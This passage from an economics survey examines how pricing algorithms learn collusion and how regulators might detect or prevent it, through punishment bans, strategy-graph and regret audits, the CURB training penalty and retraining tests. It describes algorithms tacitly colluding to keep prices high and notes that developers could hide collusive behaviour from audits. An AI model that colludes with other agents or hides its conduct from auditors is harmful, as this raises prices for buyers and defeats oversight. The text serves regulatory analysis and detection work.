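The best-known American case, against RealPage, doesn't depend on learned punishment. The US Justice Department sued the company, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, in August 2024. The attorney general alleged that the software "enables landlords to share confidential, competitively sensitive information and align their rents" (quoted in Hartline, Wang and Zhang 2025, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*). On this theory, the conduct is illegal because the landlords share private data through a common channel.

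Sivachandran and Paleja nevertheless present RealPage as an example of pricing systems that learned cartel-like behaviour from profit signals. The Q-learners in the pricing experiments differ from RealPage because each firm trains its own algorithm and sees only the prices its rival has charged publicly.

In 2024, San Francisco responded to the concern about RealPage by banning automated rent-setting. The ban applies whether or not the software punishes price cuts, but it covers only rents, so it doesn't affect firms in other markets that separately train their own algorithms.

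### A ban on algorithms that punish

Harrington proposes to fill this gap by prohibiting pricing algorithms that contain a reward-punishment scheme, whatever the firms intended. In a market with only two possible prices, the ban would cover any algorithm whose price depends on its rival's past prices. Harrington doesn't recommend so broad a ban for real markets, where a firm may need its rivals' prices to estimate demand. A practical ban would have to allow responses to market conditions and forbid those that punish a rival.

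He suggests working out which properties to ban by training many algorithms in simulated markets and looking for properties that appear when prices are high but not when they are competitive. Researchers would then forbid those properties and repeat the training to see whether prices fall. He thinks a US ban could rest on the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition".

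An investigator can read a Q-learner's strategy from its table, but can learn little about how a neural network sets prices from its code. Harrington therefore proposes feeding price histories into the algorithm and recording the prices it returns. If two histories differ only in the rival's prices, any difference in the output shows how the algorithm responds to the rival.

Harrington acknowledges that the number of possible histories to test is enormous, and that an algorithm that keeps learning may have changed since it charged the suspicious prices. Hartline, Long and Zhang add that the simulated inputs may differ from those the algorithm receives in the market. A developer could also hide the collusive behaviour from the test, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions.

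A more basic problem is to choose a property that separates colluding algorithms from competing ones. Harrington measures this with a likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{\Pr(\text{prohibited} \mid \text{collusive})}{\Pr(\text{prohibited} \mid \text{competitive})}.$$

Regulators may not be able to identify collusion by testing whether a rival loses money when it cuts its price, though this is the obvious property to prohibit. In Frick's experiments, price cuts were unprofitable less often at the end of training (36%) than early on, when prices were still near the competitive level (41%). If these two stages stand for collusion and competition, the property is about 0.9 times as common under collusion as under competition, so finding it would be slight evidence against collusion. Checking whether the algorithm takes its rival's prices as an input would also fail to detect Courthoud's algorithms,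 which learned to punish themselves.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, look for a more distinctive property, a bottleneck on the way back to the high price. They record the price each frozen algorithm sets in every state, then draw an arrow from each state to the one that follows. A version of the test market with three prices has nine states. In a typical competitive equilibrium, all nine lead straight to the low price. In a typical collusive equilibrium, seven lead to the high price only after a period in which both firms charge the low price. This bottleneck suggests punishment followed by forgiveness.

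They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners in the standard test market, with discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. The strength of the bottleneck and two related measures each correlated with the profit gain, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value. The method requires no information about costs or demand, but the investigator needs to query every firm's algorithm. It also misses grim trigger, because prices never recover once punishment begins. Even a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in the profit gain unexplained, so the measures are better suited to choosing which firms to investigate than to proving a violation.

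Eschenbaum and Meylahn also count it as a sign of collusion when most states lead back to the same resting point. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used the same fact to argue that the return to high prices is poor evidence of punishment. These positions are compatible because a feature can help predict high prices without causing them. But Harrington's ban has to target a feature that causes high prices, since otherwise firms could remove the feature and keep the prices.

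### Penalising punishment during training

Sivachandran and Paleja's method, CURB, is meant to prevent algorithms from learning punishment. It first classifies the rival's recent prices as defection or cooperation. In the pricing experiments, a price counts as defection if it is below the recent median.

CURB then compares the prices that the algorithm charges after each kind of behaviour. The measure is the total variation distance,

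$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_p \bigl|\Pr(p \mid \text{defection}) - \Pr(p \mid \text{cooperation})\bigr|,$$

which is 0 if the algorithm ignores what its rival did and 1 if it never charges the same price in both cases. Here is an invented example with three prices:

| Algorithm's price | After cooperation | After defection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.93 | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| 1.70 | 15% | 30% | 15 points |
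| 1.47 | 5% | 60% | 55 points |

The differences add up to 140 points, and half of that gives a distance of 0.70.

The next step is to subtract a penalty of $\lambda \times TV$ from the algorithm's reward in every period. Sivachandran and Paleja measure profit as a fraction of monopoly profit. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the algorithm in the example loses 0.35 per period. It gains 0.34 by moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price, so the penalty is larger than the gain from colluding.

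The penalty would not affect two algorithms that charged the monopoly price unconditionally. Every 100 periods, CURB therefore also gives each algorithm five invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival without retaliation. These experiences raise the algorithm's estimate of the value of a price cut.

Sivachandran and Paleja prove that with two firms and a large enough $\lambda$, learning cannot settle on a penal code in which the firms would actually punish each other. A penal code is an equilibrium in which every deviation leads to a prescribed punishment. The theorem doesn't guarantee competitive prices, and it doesn't cover the invented experiences.

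The required penalty is also much larger than any in the experiments. If CURB classifies every defection correctly, the threshold is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})^2}{(1-\delta)\,\Delta^*},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible profits and $\Delta^*$ is the discounted loss from being punished. In the standard test market, this comes to about 3 if the firms support the monopoly price with grim trigger, and about 60 if the punishment is a single period at the competitive price. The experiments never used a $\lambda$ above 0.5.

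The proof also appears to have a gap. In any period, the penalty is the same whichever price the algorithm charges, so once learning has settled, it lowers all the estimates equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. The proof includes this point, and its next step is the claim that a rule without punishment would earn more overall. But Q-learning compares only prices within a state, not whole rules, so two algorithms that punish each other could apparently keep doing so under any penalty. The penalty may still have an effect during training, because each update lowers only the estimate for the price just charged in that state, which makes the algorithm more likely to try other prices.

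The experimental results are nevertheless strong. Sivachandran and Paleja ran each version 20 times in the standard test market. The average profit gain fell from 88% without CURB to 0.3% with $\lambda = 0.2$, at which both firms charged about 1.47. A $\lambda$ of 0.05 made little difference, and 0.1 removed only part of the collusion. With three firms, profits came close to the competitive level at $\lambda = 0.5$ but not at 0.2. In a Cournot market, where firms choose quantities, CURB with $\lambda = 0.5$ reduced the profit gain to zero, while hiding each firm's output from its rival only partly reduced it.

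At $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty alone only partly lowered profits, and the invented experiences alone left them near their usual level. In a separate test of the penalty alone at $\lambda = 0.5$, the rival no longer responded when one firm was forced to cut its price. If the smaller penalty also removed this response, the remaining profits can't have depended on it.

The assumption that colluding Q-learners follow penal codes is also doubtful. The algorithms in the 2020 experiments almost never had the subgame-perfect strategies that a penal code requires, so even a correct version of the theorem would cover few of them. The penalty also doesn't apply to high prices that involve no threat, because the total variation distance is zero for memoryless algorithms and for the seller in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model that never reacts to its rival.

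Discouraging learned punishment could penalise competition too. A firm that cuts its price to win back customers from a cheaper rival also charges different prices depending on whether its rival's price was high or low. In markets where firms take turns setting prices, such as Klein's, this cut can be the most profitable immediate reply, and discouraging it could keep prices up. Firms would also have little reason to adopt CURB voluntarily, and its invented experiences rely on the true profit formula, which a real firm wouldn't know.

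### Auditing what the firm could have earned

A regulator could instead examine the outcome rather than the strategy. The most direct way is to compare prices with the competitive level, but this requires knowing costs and demand. Hartline, Long and Zhang propose testing whether a seller could have earned more by changing its prices, given what its rivals actually charged.

Their measure is calibrated regret. For every price the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned the most in the periods when the seller charged it. Over $T$ periods, the regret is

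$$R = \max_{\sigma}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_t(\sigma(p_t))-u_t(p_t)\right],$$

where $u_t(p)$ is the profit from charging $p$ in period $t$ and $\sigma$ assigns a replacement to each price. If regret shrinks towards zero over time, the seller passes.

Suppose both firms in the test market always charge 1.78. Each earns 0.32 per period, but could have earned about 0.36 by charging 1.60 against the same rival prices. The regret is about 0.03 and doesn't shrink over time. It would be zero if both charged the competitive price. The calculation leaves out any retaliation a price cut would have provoked, so the firms fail the regret test whether punishment supports their prices or neither has noticed that undercutting is profitable. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) mentions both causes of high prices, learned tit-for-tat and statistical mistakes.

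Calibrated regret measures how much more a seller could have earned by replacing each of its prices separately. In one of Hartline, Long and Zhang's examples, a seller can recognise buyers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so it would pass a test that only considered charging every buyer the same price. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret includes those missed earnings.

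The auditor needs only a log of one seller's prices, its sales and the probability with which it chose each price, not source code or data from rivals. The log doesn't show what the seller would have sold at other prices, so the auditor must estimate this from periods when the seller charged them. The 2024 version of the audit therefore requires sellers to charge every price occasionally. The 2025 version drops this requirement but assumes the worst about prices that a seller never tried. Both versions need a lot of data, so they best suit online markets with frequent sales.

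Uncertainty about costs can hide collusion, because a high price may be the best choice for a firm with high costs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang simulated two memoryless Q-learners for a million periods. Most runs ended with prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but fell to about 0.003 if the auditor thought the cost might be 0.30. With a regret limit of 0.006, for example, the seller would fail the audit if the auditor knew its cost, but pass if the auditor considered a cost of 0.30 plausible.

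The audit also applies to collusion without threats. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model, the seller that learns passes because it has almost no regret. Hartline and colleagues point out that the other seller would fail. It earns about 0.37, but could have earned nearly 1 by always charging slightly less than the learner.

Some sellers would fail the audit without colluding, because their software is poor at finding profitable prices. Hartline, Long and Zhang consider this acceptable because algorithms that pass are readily available. A larger objection, which comes from Breyer, is that the audit effectively requires firms to choose prices as if their rivals wouldn't react, which would prohibit some ordinary foresight. A firm that keeps its price up because it expects a rival to match any cut would fail even if no one had ever threatened it.

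An audit of individual sellers can also miss harm caused by correlation between their choices. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which the highest bidder pays its bid. If two bidders each bid a random amount between 0 and 1, the highest bid averages 2/3 when they bid independently but only 1/2 when their bids are always identical. The seller loses a quarter of its revenue, although each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases. A regret audit may miss this too if honest bidders' records contain similar random variation. In an experiment with twenty language models, the unexplained parts of the bids were weakly correlated (0.053) between two copies of the same model and almost uncorrelated between different models. Finding such a pattern requires data from several firms at once.

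### Matching the remedy to the mechanism

Courthoud proposes a third kind of test, which retrains one algorithm while its rivals' strategies stay fixed. If the algorithm finds a more profitable strategy, the original prices were probably not competitive. A regulator could hardly hold a whole market fixed, so Courthoud also developed a version that retrains the algorithm on one firm's own recent records.

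The three tests would detect different kinds of collusion:

| Why prices are high | Response to a rival's price cut | Regret audit | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment deters every deviation | detects | detects | misses |
| Punishment deters only one-period cuts | detects | detects | detects |
| The algorithm punishes only itself | misses | detects | detects |
| Neither firm has learned that undercutting pays | misses | detects | detects |

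One would expect these results with enough data and known costs. Retraining misses the first case because no firm can profit by deviating from perfectly enforced collusion. A regulator relying on retraining would therefore clear the firms that best fit Harrington's definition of collusion and fail those whose high prices come from mistakes.

If punishment keeps prices high, Harrington's ban and CURB both address the cause. If the algorithms have failed to learn that undercutting pays, a better remedy is to make them learn it, for instance by having them update their estimates for every price, as in Asker and colleagues' experiments. But this would not help if the threat of punishment makes undercutting unprofitable. Where firms pool private data through shared software, as the Justice Department alleged against RealPage, the natural remedy is to restrict the data, but that would not affect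 algorithms that learn separately from public prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso view coordination as a property of the pair rather than of either algorithm, so they suggest that regulators monitor prices and disrupt established pairings, for example through the entry of new firms or by having firms retrain their algorithms. This would work on algorithms that have stopped learning, but those that keep learning recover most of their lost profits after being re-matched, so a regulator would have to keep disrupting the pairings.
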